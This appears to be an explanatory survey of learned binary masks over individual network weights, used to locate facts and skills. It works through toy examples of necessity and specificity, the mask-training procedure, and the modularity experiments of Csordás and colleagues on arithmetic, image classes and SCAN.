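# Learned masks over individual weights: locating knowledge and skills in neural networks

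## What a weight mask is and what it is meant to locate

A weight mask assigns a 1 or a 0 to each parameter of a trained neural network. A 1 selects the parameter and a 0 leaves it out. The parameters stay frozen at their trained values. Researchers search for a mask that selects a small set of weights on which some function of the network depends, such as adding two numbers or completing the sentence "A cafe is a".

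Applying a mask m to a network with parameters θ gives a masked network with parameters m ⊙ θ, where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. For example, in *Piggyback* (Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik, 2018), the mask [0, 1, 1, 0] turns the weights [0.1, 0.9, −0.5, 1] into [0, 0.9, −0.5, 0]. The weights that a mask selects form a subnetwork. Setting only those weights to zero gives the remaining model, (1 − m) ⊙ θ.

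### The network and its parts

Most parameters of a network are weights, and each weight is the strength of one connection. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A layer is a stage of the computation that works on the output of the layer before it.

Current language models are mostly transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has its own running list of numbers, the residual stream. A layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that works on each position separately. Heads and MLPs take their input from the residual stream and add their output back to it. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*,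 the stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the input and everything that earlier components have added. This means a head in the second layer can directly affect an MLP in the twentieth. A connection from the output of one component to the input of a later one is called an edge.

These units differ greatly in size. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied five language models with roughly two to four billion weights each. The models had between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks in total, and between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. A weight mask is finer-grained than either division because it works on individual weights.

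During pretraining, an optimization procedure adjusts all of a language model's weights until the model is good at predicting missing or upcoming tokens in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples, often for a single task such as telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. The weight update, θ_ft − θ_pre, is the fine-tuned weights minus the pretrained weights. It contains one number for each weight, the amount by which fine-tuning changed it.

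### Necessary, sufficient and specific

Saying that a function depends on certain weights can mean several things. Barez and colleagues call a part of a network necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when the part is removed, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs with only that part active. Specificity matters as much for localization. A set of weights is specific to a function if removing it leaves other functions almost unharmed.

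A network with four weights can show the difference between these. It has one input, one hidden neuron and two lamps, P and Q. Weight *a* runs from the input to the hidden neuron, *b* from the hidden neuron to P, *c* from the hidden neuron to Q, and *d* directly from the input to Q. All four weights equal 1, the hidden neuron passes on whatever reaches it, and a lamp lights when it receives 0.5 or more. With an input of 1, both lamps light. The table shows the result of keeping some weights and removing others by setting them to zero.

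| Selected weights | Keep only these | Remove only these |
|---|---|---|
| *b* | both dark | P dark, Q lit |
| *a*, *b* | P lit, Q dark | P dark, Q lit |
| *d* | P dark, Q lit | both lit |
| *c*, *d* | P dark, Q lit | P lit, Q dark |
| *a*, *d* | P dark, Q lit | both dark |

Weight *b* is necessary for lighting P and specific to it, since Q stays lit without *b*. It is not sufficient, because without *a* nothing reaches the hidden neuron. The pair *a*, *b* passes all the tests. For lamp Q, weight *d* is sufficient but not necessary, because *a* and *c* form a second route. The pair *a*, *d* is necessary and sufficient for Q, but it is not specific, because removing it also darkens P.

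A mask that selects *d* and a mask that selects *a* and *c* both light the lamp, so there are two routes to Q. The masks have no weights in common, so their overlap, the number of weights that both select divided by the number that either selects, is zero. Anyone who found only one of them and announced the location of Q would be claiming too much. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make this point more generally in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If removing a part changes the behaviour on the tested prompts, that shows that the removal affects those prompts, but does not yet establish a unique location.

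In a real network the outcome is a matter of degree. Accuracy falls by some amount, and it tends to fall a little whichever weights one removes, simply because the network has become smaller. Li and Subramani correct for this with a random control. They study circuits, which are small sets of components responsible for a task, and for each circuit they also remove a random set of the same size and the same mix of component types. Their measure is

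necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model.

A value near zero means that the circuit mattered no more than an arbitrary piece of the network. One test of specificity holds the task fixed and compares the damage from removing its own circuit with the average damage from removing other tasks' circuits. Studies of weight masks more often hold the mask fixed and run the remaining model on control data, examples on which it should behave as before. The two tests can disagree. In the toy network, removing *b* does not harm Q, so *b* looks specific to P on control data. But removing the pair *a*, *d*, which a search for Q might well return, darkens P as much as removing *b* does, so *b* does not look specific on the first test.

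### Zero or the pretrained value

Researchers switch a weight off by replacing its value. In the toy network the replacement was zero, which is also the usual choice for knowledge that a model already has after pretraining. No earlier version of the model had everything except that knowledge, so there is no more natural value to restore.

For a skill that comes from fine-tuning there is such a version. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, leave every unselected weight at its pretrained value and give only the selected ones their fine-tuned values. They call this grafting, and the selected set is the grafting region. With γ for the mask, the grafted model is

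γ ⊙ θ_ft + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_pre = θ_pre + γ ⊙ (θ_ft − θ_pre).

The right-hand side is more informative. There, the mask selects from the weight update, and the whole pretrained model is kept regardless of what the mask selects.

Suppose that in the toy network *b* was only 0.2 after pretraining, too weak to light P, and that fine-tuning raised it to 1 and changed nothing else. Grafting the fine-tuned *b* onto the pretrained network lights P. Keeping *b* and setting the other weights to zero leaves P dark, as the table shows. Both results are correct, because *b* is all that fine-tuning changed, but lighting P also requires *a*, which pretraining had already supplied.

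What a mask locates depends on the baseline, meaning the values given to the unselected weights. A baseline of zero tests which part of the network could do the task alone, while a baseline of pretrained values tests which part of the change made by fine-tuning is enough, given what the model could already do. The second part should be much smaller. In RoBERTa, a 2019 language model with about 85 million weights open to selection, Panigrahi and colleagues recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned performance by grafting about 0.01% of the parameters. When they instead set the unselected weights to zero, without any retraining, even masks that kept 90% of the parameters failed to capture the skill. The 0.01% is therefore the size of a sufficient change, not of everything the model uses to classify a film review.

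Removing selected weights can mean resetting them to their pretrained values, which undoes part of fine-tuning, or setting them to zero, which may also destroy abilities the model had before fine-tuning.

### Facts as triplets

"Knowledge" needs a definition that a computer can score. In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) represent a fact as a triplet of a head, a relation and a tail, such as (cafe, IsA, restaurant). They use a template to turn the triplet into a sentence, remove the tail to leave the prompt "A cafe is a", and measure the probability that the model assigns to "restaurant" as the next token.

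They measure the model's confidence by its perplexity, which is lower when the model is more confident. For a one-token answer, perplexity is 1/p, where p is the probability of the correct token. For several tokens or facts, it is the exponential of the average of −log p. A probability of one half gives a perplexity of 2, and a probability of 1% gives 100.

Perplexity on real facts can be high. On small sets of triplets from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, the average perplexity of the smallest version of the language model GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) ranged from 51.9 for a set about buildings to 299.9 for a set about magnitudes, which correspond to probabilities of about 2% and 0.3% for the right word. The conditions were favourable, since Bayazit and colleagues used only one-token tails and picked the wording with the lowest perplexity for each triplet. A fact in this sense is something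 the model favours, often only weakly. The experiments test how far perplexity rises on the target facts when the selected weights are set to zero, and whether it changes little on other triplets and on ordinary text.

### From pruning to explanation

The practice of switching off parts of a trained network is nearly as old as the modern way of training one. At the end of the 1980s, Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, defined the relevance of a unit as the network's error without it minus the error with it. They attached a coefficient to each unit, where 0 cuts the unit off and 1 leaves it alone, which is effectively a mask over units. They wanted to understand networks as well as improve them. In one of their demonstrations, the output depended only on the first of four inputs, but the second and third also correlated with the output. After training, the connections from the four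 inputs had average strengths of 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01. These weights suggest that the second input contributed a fair amount, but the relevance measure attributed almost everything to the first, which shows that large weights need not be the ones that matter.

Mozer and Smolensky remarked that the same procedure could be applied to single connections. LeCun, Denker and Solla (1989), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, pruned single weights, using the second derivatives of the error to choose them, mainly to improve generalization and speed up learning. Later work used pruning to reduce the memory and computation that networks need. The method in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015) was to train a network, delete every connection weaker than a threshold, and retrain the rest. The retraining was essential for accuracy. It is harmless for compression but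 a serious drawback for localization, because the retrained weights may do the job in a way that the original network never did.

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) trained a randomly initialized network, pruned its smallest weights, and reset the remaining weights to their values before training. When retrained, the smaller network matched the full network's accuracy in at most the same number of steps. They called such subnetworks winning tickets and hypothesized that a dense, randomly initialized network contains one. The winning tickets they found were 10–20% of the size of the original networks, or less. Their accuracy depended on the initial values. In a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, winning tickets stayed accurate until only about 2.9% of the weights remained, but with the same mask and new random initial values, accuracy began to drop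 when 21.1% remained.

Their "sparsity" is the fraction of weights kept, so 25% means that three quarters of the weights are removed. Panigrahi and colleagues' figure of 0.01% is also the fraction selected, whereas a mask that Bayazit and colleagues describe as 98.6% sparse selects 1.4% of the weights.

A winning ticket identifies weights that can learn, not where a trained network stores anything. In at least one later setting, many different subsets of weights can also work. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) trained language models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, updating only a random 1% of the weights. Nearly all of the 20 random masks they tried did as well as training every weight, although any two masks had an overlap of only about 0.005.

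Mallya and colleagues froze the weights of an image classifier and learned only a mask and a new output layer for each new task. On bird species, the masked network had an error rate of 21.0%, compared with 21.3% for a separately fine-tuned copy and 36.5% when only the output layer was new. Each mask takes one bit per weight, so a network storing 32-bit weights grows by about 3% per task. Researchers have since applied the idea to large language models. In *Boosting Large Language Models with Mask Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) learned which 10% of the weights to remove in certain layers of a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model. This raised its score on an instruction-following test from 59.6 to 65.6, while random removal lowered it slightly.

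These successes make it harder to use masks as evidence of what a network has learned. The frozen classifier had never learned bird species as a separate task, so the mask created that function from weights that served another purpose. Masks can do this even with untrained weights. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) describes an earlier result in which a large image network with random weights contained a subnetwork as accurate as a smaller trained network. When the weights a mask keeps perform well on their own, the performance may therefore be due more to the search for the mask than to what the network had learned. Tests that remove an ability are less prone to this problem, because the network must have the ability before the mask is applied.

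In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) took the step from compressing or reusing a network to explaining it. They defined a module by its function, as the subset of weights responsible for a given subtask. They chose single weights because they saw neurons as mere "wires", since two computations can pass through the same neuron using different weights. They train a mask on one subtask while the weights stay frozen, then test both the selected weights and the remaining model on that subtask and on another. They note that testing the remaining model works only if the two functions share no weights. In the toy network, removing *a*, *c* and *d*, all the weights that can help to light Q, also darkens P, because both lamps use *a*.

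## How a mask over individual weights is trained

A network with N weights has 2^N possible masks. For 300 weights, that is already more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so it is impossible to try them all. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, adjusts each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of error. It does not work directly on a mask, because each entry must be 0 or 1 and so cannot change slightly. Csordás and colleagues therefore give each weight a keep-probability, which can change gradually. Bayazit and colleagues later adopted the method for language models.

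### The training loop

The procedure starts from a trained network with frozen weights. Each weight gets a logit l, a number that can take any value. The sigmoid function σ(l) = 1/(1 + e^−l) turns the logit into a keep-probability between 0 and 1. All logits start at 2.197, which corresponds to a keep-probability of 0.9. Csordás and colleagues then repeat four steps:

1. For each weight, draw two random numbers U1 and U2, uniform between 0 and 1, and compute s = σ((l − log(log U1 / log U2)) / τ). The constant τ is the temperature.
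2. Set b = 1 if s is above 0.5, and b = 0 otherwise.
3. Multiply each weight by its b and run the masked network on examples of the target task.
4. Add a sparsity penalty, α times the sum of all logits, to the loss on those examples, and adjust the logits by gradient descent.

After the last round, the random draws stop, and the final mask keeps every weight whose keep-probability is above 0.5. By then the probabilities are generally close to 0 or 1, so the exact threshold matters little. The target task is normally part of what the network was originally trained on, such as the additions from a mixture of additions and multiplications, so the network already has the ability that the mask is supposed to locate.

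The formula in step 1 is a two-option case of a sampling method from *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016). To choose among options at random, one adds Gumbel noise to each option's logit and picks the option with the largest sum. Here the options are to keep the weight, with logit l, and to drop it, with logit 0. The term −log(log U1 / log U2) is the difference between the two noise values.

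### One weight by hand

For example, suppose a weight has its starting logit of 2.197 and the temperature is 1. If U1 and U2 are both 0.5, the ratio of their logarithms is 1 and the noise term is zero. Then s = σ(2.197) = 0.9, and the weight stays. If U1 = 0.01 and U2 = 0.9, the ratio is about 43.7, and its logarithm is 3.78. Then s = σ(−1.58) ≈ 0.17, and the weight drops out for this round.

Rearranging the formula shows that the weight stays whenever U1 is greater than U2 raised to the power e^l. Here e^l is 9, so the weight stays with probability 1 − ∫₀¹ u⁹ du = 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. For any logit l, the same calculation gives a probability of σ(l). The temperature cancels out, so it has no effect on how often a weight stays.

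Step 2 creates a difficulty for gradient descent. Raising s from 0.17 to 0.18 leaves b at 0, so the loss does not respond and the logit would never move. The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, which uses the hard 0 or 1 when running the network but the slope of s when computing gradients. In symbols,

b = [1(s > 0.5) − s]_stop + s,

where 1(s > 0.5) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not, and the gradient calculation treats the bracket marked "stop" as a constant. The two copies of s cancel in value, which leaves exactly 0 or 1, but only the second copy has a slope.

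Suppose the frozen weight is 0.8 and the loss falls by 0.5 per unit increase in the masked weight. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit is then −0.5 × 0.8 × s(1 − s)/τ. For the draw with s = 0.9, this is −0.036, so gradient descent raises the logit. For the draw with s = 0.17, the factor s(1 − s) is 0.14, so even a weight that has just dropped out can recover. The penalty adds α to the derivative. If α is 0.001, the logit still rises. If a weight has no influence on the loss, the derivative is just α, and gradient descent lowers the logit until the weight is masked out.

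The straight-through gradient is an approximation, but Csordás and colleagues point out that its errors do not build up from layer to layer, because the mask acts directly on the parameters and each gradient path passes through at most one such estimator. They also argue that the temperature can be chosen freely, because it does not change the keep-probability and their optimizer, Adam, rescales gradients anyway. They set it to 1. This argument seems slightly too strong, since the temperature also affects s. With τ = 0.1, the draw of two 0.5s gives an s within a billionth of 1 and almost no gradient, while a draw close to the threshold multiplies the gradient by 2.5. The logit's training then depends on rare, large gradients. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026), a paper on estimators of this kind, describes the general trade-off as low bias but high variance at low temperatures.

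Even at a temperature of 1, a single random mask gives a noisy gradient because all the weights vary at once. Csordás and colleagues usually split each batch of 128 examples into four parts and apply a different random mask to each part. For some harder problems, they use eight masks.

### Why the mask is binary

Training draws random binary masks from the weights' keep-probabilities. Multiplying each weight by its keep-probability would be simpler, but such a soft mask can rescale weights and so build a function the network never computed. For example, suppose a neuron adds two inputs, x1 and x2, with both weights equal to 1. A binary mask can only leave the sum unchanged or reduce it to x1, x2 or 0, but a soft mask of 0.5 and 0.5 turns it into the average. If the target task were averaging, the network with the soft mask would perform it perfectly, and one might wrongly conclude that the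 original network contained an averaging module.

A soft mask is reasonable when the aim is to adapt a model rather than explain it. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses one to adapt models that answer questions about images. Each weight can end up anywhere between zero and its pretrained value. It cannot change sign or grow in magnitude, but the masked model can still compute many new functions.

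Binary masks can create new functions too, as the masks for bird species did. Csordás and colleagues checked for this by masking only about half of a network, either the layers near the input or those near the output. If the mask had changed the computation, the masked half should no longer have worked with the unmasked half. Accuracy fell only slightly in almost all configurations. The exception was masking the early layers of a large network that performed two separate additions. A smaller network on the same task did not have this problem. They suspect that the large network combined several alternative pathways and that the mask cut some of them in half.

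### Keeping what a task needs, or removing what a fact needs

Csordás and colleagues train a mask to keep the weights a task needs. The masked network has to perform the task, and the penalty removes the weights it doesn't need. Panigrahi and colleagues search for grafting regions with the same aim, but set the weights outside the region to their pretrained values instead of zero. Bayazit and colleagues do the opposite and train a mask to remove the weights a fact needs. Their loss is low when the remaining model fails on the target facts but behaves as before on control data.

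The two goals can select different weights for the same function. Keeping finds a sufficient set and removing finds a necessary one, and a set can be one without being the other. In the toy network, lamp Q has two routes, one through *a* and *c* and one through *d*. The smallest mask that keeps Q lit selects only *d*, but a mask that darkens Q while P stays lit must select both *c* and *d*. The reverse holds for P, where keeping the lamp lit takes both *a* and *b* but removing either one darkens it.

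Bayazit and colleagues also tried the keeping goal on facts. It produced a very sparse subnetwork that performed well alone but was not specific to the target facts, since removing it damaged the control facts too.

The starting points differ too. Csordás and colleagues begin with nearly the whole network in place. Bayazit and colleagues start each weight with a 0.45 probability of being selected for removal. Thresholding at 0.5 therefore selects nothing initially, but a random draw with the sampling formula would still remove about 45% of the weights. In a small comparison, starting probabilities from 0.25 to 0.75 all led to masks that selected between 0.5% and 1.1% of the weights, so the starting probability has little effect on the mask's final size.

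Csordás and colleagues test whether a task depends exclusively on the weights its mask selects by inverting the mask, swapping its zeros and ones. If a module serves only task A, the original mask should preserve A but not B, and the inverted mask should do the opposite. The mask that selects only *d* for lamp Q fails this test because of the second route.

The test is informative because the training rewarded only the performance of the kept weights. When researchers train a mask for removal, they optimize for the remaining model's failure, so that failure is weak evidence by itself. Bayazit and colleagues therefore add other checks, such as new wordings of the facts and random masks that remove the same share of each part of the model.

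### Measuring overlap

Researchers can compare the masks for two tasks to count how many weights the tasks share. The overlap measure used so far is also called intersection over union (IoU). A second measure, intersection over minimum (IoMin), divides the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller mask.

Suppose one mask selects 200 weights, another selects 1,000, and they share 150. Together they select 1,050 different weights, so the IoU is 150/1,050, or about 0.14. The IoMin is 150/200 = 0.75. From the IoU alone, the tasks seem to have little in common, but the IoMin shows that most of the smaller module lies inside the larger one. If the larger mask contained all 200 weights, the IoU would still be only 0.2, while the IoMin would be 1.

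Overlap also depends on how many weights the masks select. Two random masks that each select half of a network have an expected IoU of about one third, compared with 0.005 for the random 1% masks of Adewuyi and colleagues. An IoU of 0.3 could therefore be chance if the masks select half the weights, or a very strong result if they select 1%. Csordás and colleagues avoid drawing conclusions from overlap alone where they can, and rely more on how far performance falls when they remove weights.

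IoU can also measure how similar the masks from separate training runs are. Csordás and colleagues trained ten small image classifiers and picked ten random pairs of image classes for each. They trained two masks independently for every pair of classes, and the average IoU was 93%. They add that if a network contains several interchangeable sets of weights, different runs will find different ones, which lowers the overlap even if the method works perfectly.

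### How strong the penalty should be

The choice of penalty strength α can change the conclusion. An α that is too low leaves useless weights in the mask, so two tasks seem to share more than they do, while one that is too high removes weights that the task needs. Csordás and colleagues choose α by training a mask on the network's full task, where only superfluous weights should disappear. They raise α until performance starts to drop, then lower it slightly until the masked network reaches, for example, more than 95% of its original performance. They find that the exact value matters little and carries over well between network sizes. However, networks that are too small for their task share more weights, and changing α can't correct for this.

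The penalty takes different forms. Csordás and colleagues penalize the sum of the logits, which pushes every logit down equally, however low it already is. Bayazit and colleagues penalize the average of the probabilities σ(l), which pushes a logit down most strongly when its probability is 0.5 and very little when it is close to 0 or 1. Without this penalty, their search stayed at its initial sparsity. They raise the penalty's weight from 2 to 3 over the second half of training.

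Some newer methods replace the coefficient with a limit that is easier to interpret. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) sets a maximum share of weights that the mask may remove, and its penalty is zero below that share. *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit on the task loss instead. Its algorithm increases the penalty while the loss is under the limit and decreases it when the loss is over.

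The penalty, random draws and final threshold can also combine to delete weights the network needs. Suppose ten weights are interchangeable and the network needs any one of them. If each has a keep-probability of 0.3, at least one is present in 97% of the draws, so the masked network does well throughout training. The final threshold then deletes all ten. Csordás and colleagues found this problem in a model that translated simple commands into actions. Its word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, were so large that many different sets of input weights would work, and thresholding removed the entire layer. They fixed this by shrinking the embeddings to 16 numbers per word.

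### Cost and excluded layers

A finished mask takes up little space, but training it takes nearly as much memory as fine-tuning. Each maskable weight needs a logit, a gradient for the logit, and the two running averages that the Adam optimizer keeps for it. At 32-bit precision, these take 16 gigabytes for a billion weights, in addition to the memory for the frozen weights. The frozen weights need no running averages, which saves some memory compared with methods that train both the weights and the mask. Zhang and colleagues measured peak memory on a model with a half-billion-parameter language component. Full fine-tuning took 61.2 gigabytes, soft masks over 73% of the parameters took 55.1, and masking only the attention weights (9% of the parameters) took 38.1.

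Each function requires its own mask. Csordás and colleagues trained the network in their arithmetic experiments for 20,000 steps, then trained each mask for another 20,000. Bayazit and colleagues used 40,000 steps on one graphics processor for the smallest GPT-2, and 60,000 steps on three processors for the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

Researchers usually exclude some parameters from the search. In their language experiments, Csordás and colleagues leave the word embeddings unmasked to keep the learned word representations unchanged. Bayazit and colleagues exclude the embeddings, the output layer, the biases, the normalization parameters and the lower half of the transformer's layers. In their earlier tests on the smallest GPT-2, masks trained over all 12 layers selected 4.4% of the available weights, and perplexity on control facts rose by 11.8. When they masked only the upper six layers,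 the masks selected 1.4% of the available weights, and perplexity rose by 0.4.

That is a good practical reason to leave the lower layers out, but a search restricted to the upper half cannot find anything in the lower half. The percentages also count only the weights that the mask could select, so 1.4% of those is a smaller share of the whole model.

### Other ways to build the mask

The random draws are optional. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, pass each logit through a plain sigmoid, threshold the result at 0.5 and use the straight-through gradient, though their masks cover neurons and attention heads rather than single weights. Holmov and colleagues mask single weights with a plain sigmoid and apply the threshold only after training. Their mask can therefore rescale weights during training, so it should be judged by how well it performs after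 thresholding.

Another option is to fix the number of selected weights in advance. Each weight gets a score, and the mask keeps the k weights with the largest scores, which makes a sparsity penalty unnecessary. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses this method to choose attention heads, with the same straight-through formula and a temperature that falls from 1 to 0.1 during training. *MASKerade* (2026), which uses masks to turn one set of frozen weights into several specialized subnetworks, ranks the weights across an entire matrix or within small groups, for instance keeping two out of every four. Choosing k is difficult. When Zhang and colleagues removed 0.05% of the maskable weights of their smallest model, it scored 59.1 on a test of questions about images. It scored 53.0 with 0.1% removed and 56.1 with 0.01% removed.

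In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) criticize mask learning for unstable training and laborious tuning, which they attribute to sparsity penalties and approximate gradients. Each new sparsity level also requires a new mask. They instead pick a new mask size k at random in every training step and add the same constant to all the scores so that their sigmoids sum to k. This ranks all the components, so they can get a mask of any size from one training run. Training several masks with older methods to cover the same range took about 50 times as much compute. On a public benchmark for locating the components a task depends on, their method scored 5.6, and the runner-up scored 1.95. The benchmark covers attention heads, MLP blocks and edges, so it does not show that the method would do equally well on individual weights. Their masks are also soft during training and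 hard only during evaluation.

Lin and colleagues reduce the number of mask parameters by placing a gate on every row and every column of a weight matrix. They apply the gates to the weight update from fine-tuning, and continue to train that update along with the gates instead of freezing it. An entry is selected only if both its row gate and its column gate are open. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix therefore needs 2,000 gates instead of a million logits, but the mask can no longer select an arbitrary set of weights. For example, selecting the entries at row 1, column 1 and row 2, column 2 also selects those at row 1, column 2 and row 2, column 1.

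## Do networks reuse the same weights for the same function?

Csordás and colleagues used weight masks to test trained networks for two properties. Specialization means that a network uses different weights for different functions. Reuse means that it uses the same weights whenever the same function comes up. A computer program normally has both properties. It has separate routines for addition and multiplication, and every part that needs to add calls the same addition routine.

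A network can use separate weights for different functions without reusing the same weights for the same function, and vice versa. If addition and multiplication use separate weights, further training on one can't damage the other. Reuse reduces the training data a network needs. For example, if a network computes both a × b and (c + d) × e with a single multiplier, both expressions train that multiplier, so it can learn to handle larger values of a than it would from the first expression alone.

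Weight sharing also depends on whether two functions use the same input and output units. If they do, they are likely to share weights from the start. If their inputs and outputs are separate, they can't share any weights in the first and last layers. Csordás and colleagues therefore tested for specialization with shared inputs and outputs, and for reuse with separate ones. Each setup is biased against the property being tested, so a positive result is convincing and a negative one less so.

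### Separate weights for different functions

In the first experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply two two-digit numbers and give the last two digits of the result, so 57 × 31 gives 67. The input had 40 units for the four digits and two for the operation, and both operations used the same 20 output units. The feedforward networks passed the input once through five layers of 2,000 units. The LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, applied the same weights at each of three time steps and carried a state of 256 numbers from one step to the next.

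Once the networks were almost perfect, the researchers froze the weights and trained one mask on addition and another on multiplication. Each masked network scored 100% on its own operation and at most 3% on the other. The two masks shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so the IoU could not have exceeded 1/3.8, or about 0.26, even if every addition weight was also used for multiplication.

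Removing weights gave a less clear result. Without the addition weights, the feedforward network still got 69% of multiplications right. In every other case, including both removals from the LSTM, accuracy on both operations fell to 20% or less. The researchers conclude that networks have some bias towards specialization but that the separation is limited, which is a weaker claim than their summary that many typical networks specialize.

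With the addition mask, the feedforward network tended to add even when the input specified multiplication. The LSTM instead tended to give answers that were neither the sum nor the product, which suggests that its two operations were more intertwined than the feedforward network's.

Specialization was clearer in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Csordás and colleagues trained a control mask on all ten classes and then ten more masks, each with one class left out. They fixed the mask for the output layer so that the missing class kept its output connections. In a simple network, accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60%. In ResNet-110, a much deeper network with 93% accuracy, the drop was almost 100% for some classes. Accuracy on the other classes fell little. When airplanes were left out, the network tended to classify them as birds or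 ships, probably because all three often appear against a blue background.

Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units, made the simple network more dependent on class-specific weights. Without dropout, the losses were roughly 30–40% smaller.

These weights are necessary for one class and fairly specific to it, but they may not detect features of airplanes. While the mask trains on the other nine classes, any probability the network assigns to "airplane" counts as an error. Removing weights that raise this probability reduces the error, so training may cut them for that reason as well as because of the penalty on unused weights.

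### Learning the same addition twice

To test for reuse, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to compute a + b and c + d, again keeping two digits. Each pair of numbers had its own input and output units. A network can't run two sums through one adder at once, so the feedforward network received one pair at a time, with the other inputs set to zero. One LSTM received both pairs for six steps and could work on them in any order. Another received the first pair for three steps and then the second. The two LSTMs gave similar results.

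The masks for the two pairs overlapped little. The table compares the remaining models with those from the first experiment. For the LSTM in double addition, it shows the version that received both pairs together.

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on that function | Accuracy on the other function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Addition | 13% | 69% |
| Feedforward | Multiplication | 17% | 20% |
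| LSTM | Addition | 2% | 6% |
| LSTM | Multiplication | 2% | 1% |
| Feedforward | First sum | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Second sum | 21% | 92% |
| LSTM | First sum | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | Second sum | 2% | 99% |

Two copies of addition were thus much easier to separate than addition and multiplication. A well-organized program would reuse one addition routine and keep multiplication separate. Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the functions are.

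To check whether the masks can detect sharing, the researchers took a trained feedforward network and copied the input and output weights of one pair over those of the other, so that the hidden layers could no longer distinguish the pairs. Masks trained on this network shared almost all their hidden weights.

The first and last layers have to use separate weights for the two sums, which could by itself explain why the sums look separate. To test the hidden layers, the researchers removed the first sum's weights from those layers alone and gave the outer layers a mask trained on the full task. The feedforward network then scored 7% on the first sum and 62% on the second, and the LSTM scored 16% and 97%. This suggests that the hidden layers also use at least partly separate weights for the two sums.

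A third variant, in which the researchers left the outer layers unmasked, is harder to explain. The networks scored around 90% on both sums, including the one whose hidden weights had been removed. Apparently the hidden layers contained several sets of weights that could do the same addition. This somewhat weakens the case against reuse, since the two masks may have selected different sets by chance even if each set could do both sums. Comparing two masks trained on the same sum would help to settle this, but the repeat runs that gave an IoU of 93% used image classifiers rather than these networks.

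### Sharing when space runs out

Csordás and colleagues also looked for reuse in a series of related tasks. They took images of handwritten digits and scrambled the pixels with a different fixed permutation for each task. A network that has learned one permutation can reuse all its later layers for the next, because a new first layer is enough to undo the new permutation.

The researchers trained a four-layer network on 11 permutations in turn, training the weights and the mask together. After each task, they froze the weights in use, reinitialized the free ones and started a new mask. They reset the first layer every time so that earlier tasks could never stop it from adapting. The later layers could therefore have reused all their weights across tasks, but they shared less than 20% while enough weights were free. Sharing became substantial only when the free weights ran out, which happened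 first in the output layer, the smallest.

Sharing in the later layers rose considerably when the starting keep-probabilities favored old weights (about 0.88, versus 0.27 for new ones). By default, however, the training objective did not favor old weights, because the sparsity penalty is the same for old and new ones. The low sharing in the default setup is therefore weak evidence about whether reuse is difficult.

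Csordás and colleagues think reusing weights is difficult because data has to reach the shared weights. To add two pairs of numbers with the same weights, a network must bring both pairs to those weights in the same format and then send the results to different places. An ordinary layer can move data only by multiplying it by weights, which normally changes the data. Moving numbers without changing their format requires weights with a special structure, which the researchers believe networks rarely learn.

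Attention solves only part of this problem. A transformer layer applies the same weights at every position, so it could use one multiplier for both products in a × b + c × d. In a × b × c, the second multiplication needs the result of the first, so it has to happen in a later layer, which has its own weights.

The experiment with copied weights fits this account, since one set of hidden weights served both sums once the data arrived in the same format. But it doesn't show why training fails to produce a shared format. A network with 2,000 units per layer has ample room for two adders, so training may not have favored building only one. The sharing that appeared when space ran out is consistent with this simpler explanation.

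### Rules or patterns

A network that learns a function again for each place it needs it may also fail to apply a known rule to new cases. Csordás and colleagues examined this with SCAN, a dataset that pairs simple commands with actions, such as "jump twice" with "JUMP JUMP". Some versions of SCAN leave certain combinations out of the training set. In the "add jump" version, the training set contains "jump" only as a command on its own, and the test set contains longer commands that include it.

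Earlier work had shown that networks do badly on such test sets, which could have two causes. A network may learn the right rules but not recognize that "jump" is a verb like "walk". Or it may learn no general rule for "twice" and only memorize patterns that require a certain output.

To rule out the first cause as the whole explanation, the researchers trained an LSTM and a small transformer on all kinds of commands. They then froze the weights and trained a mask on the restricted training set. They reasoned that if the network has one rule for "twice", the mask must keep that rule to handle "walk twice", so "jump twice" should still work. But accuracy on the held-back commands fell sharply, though it stayed higher than in networks trained only on the restricted set.

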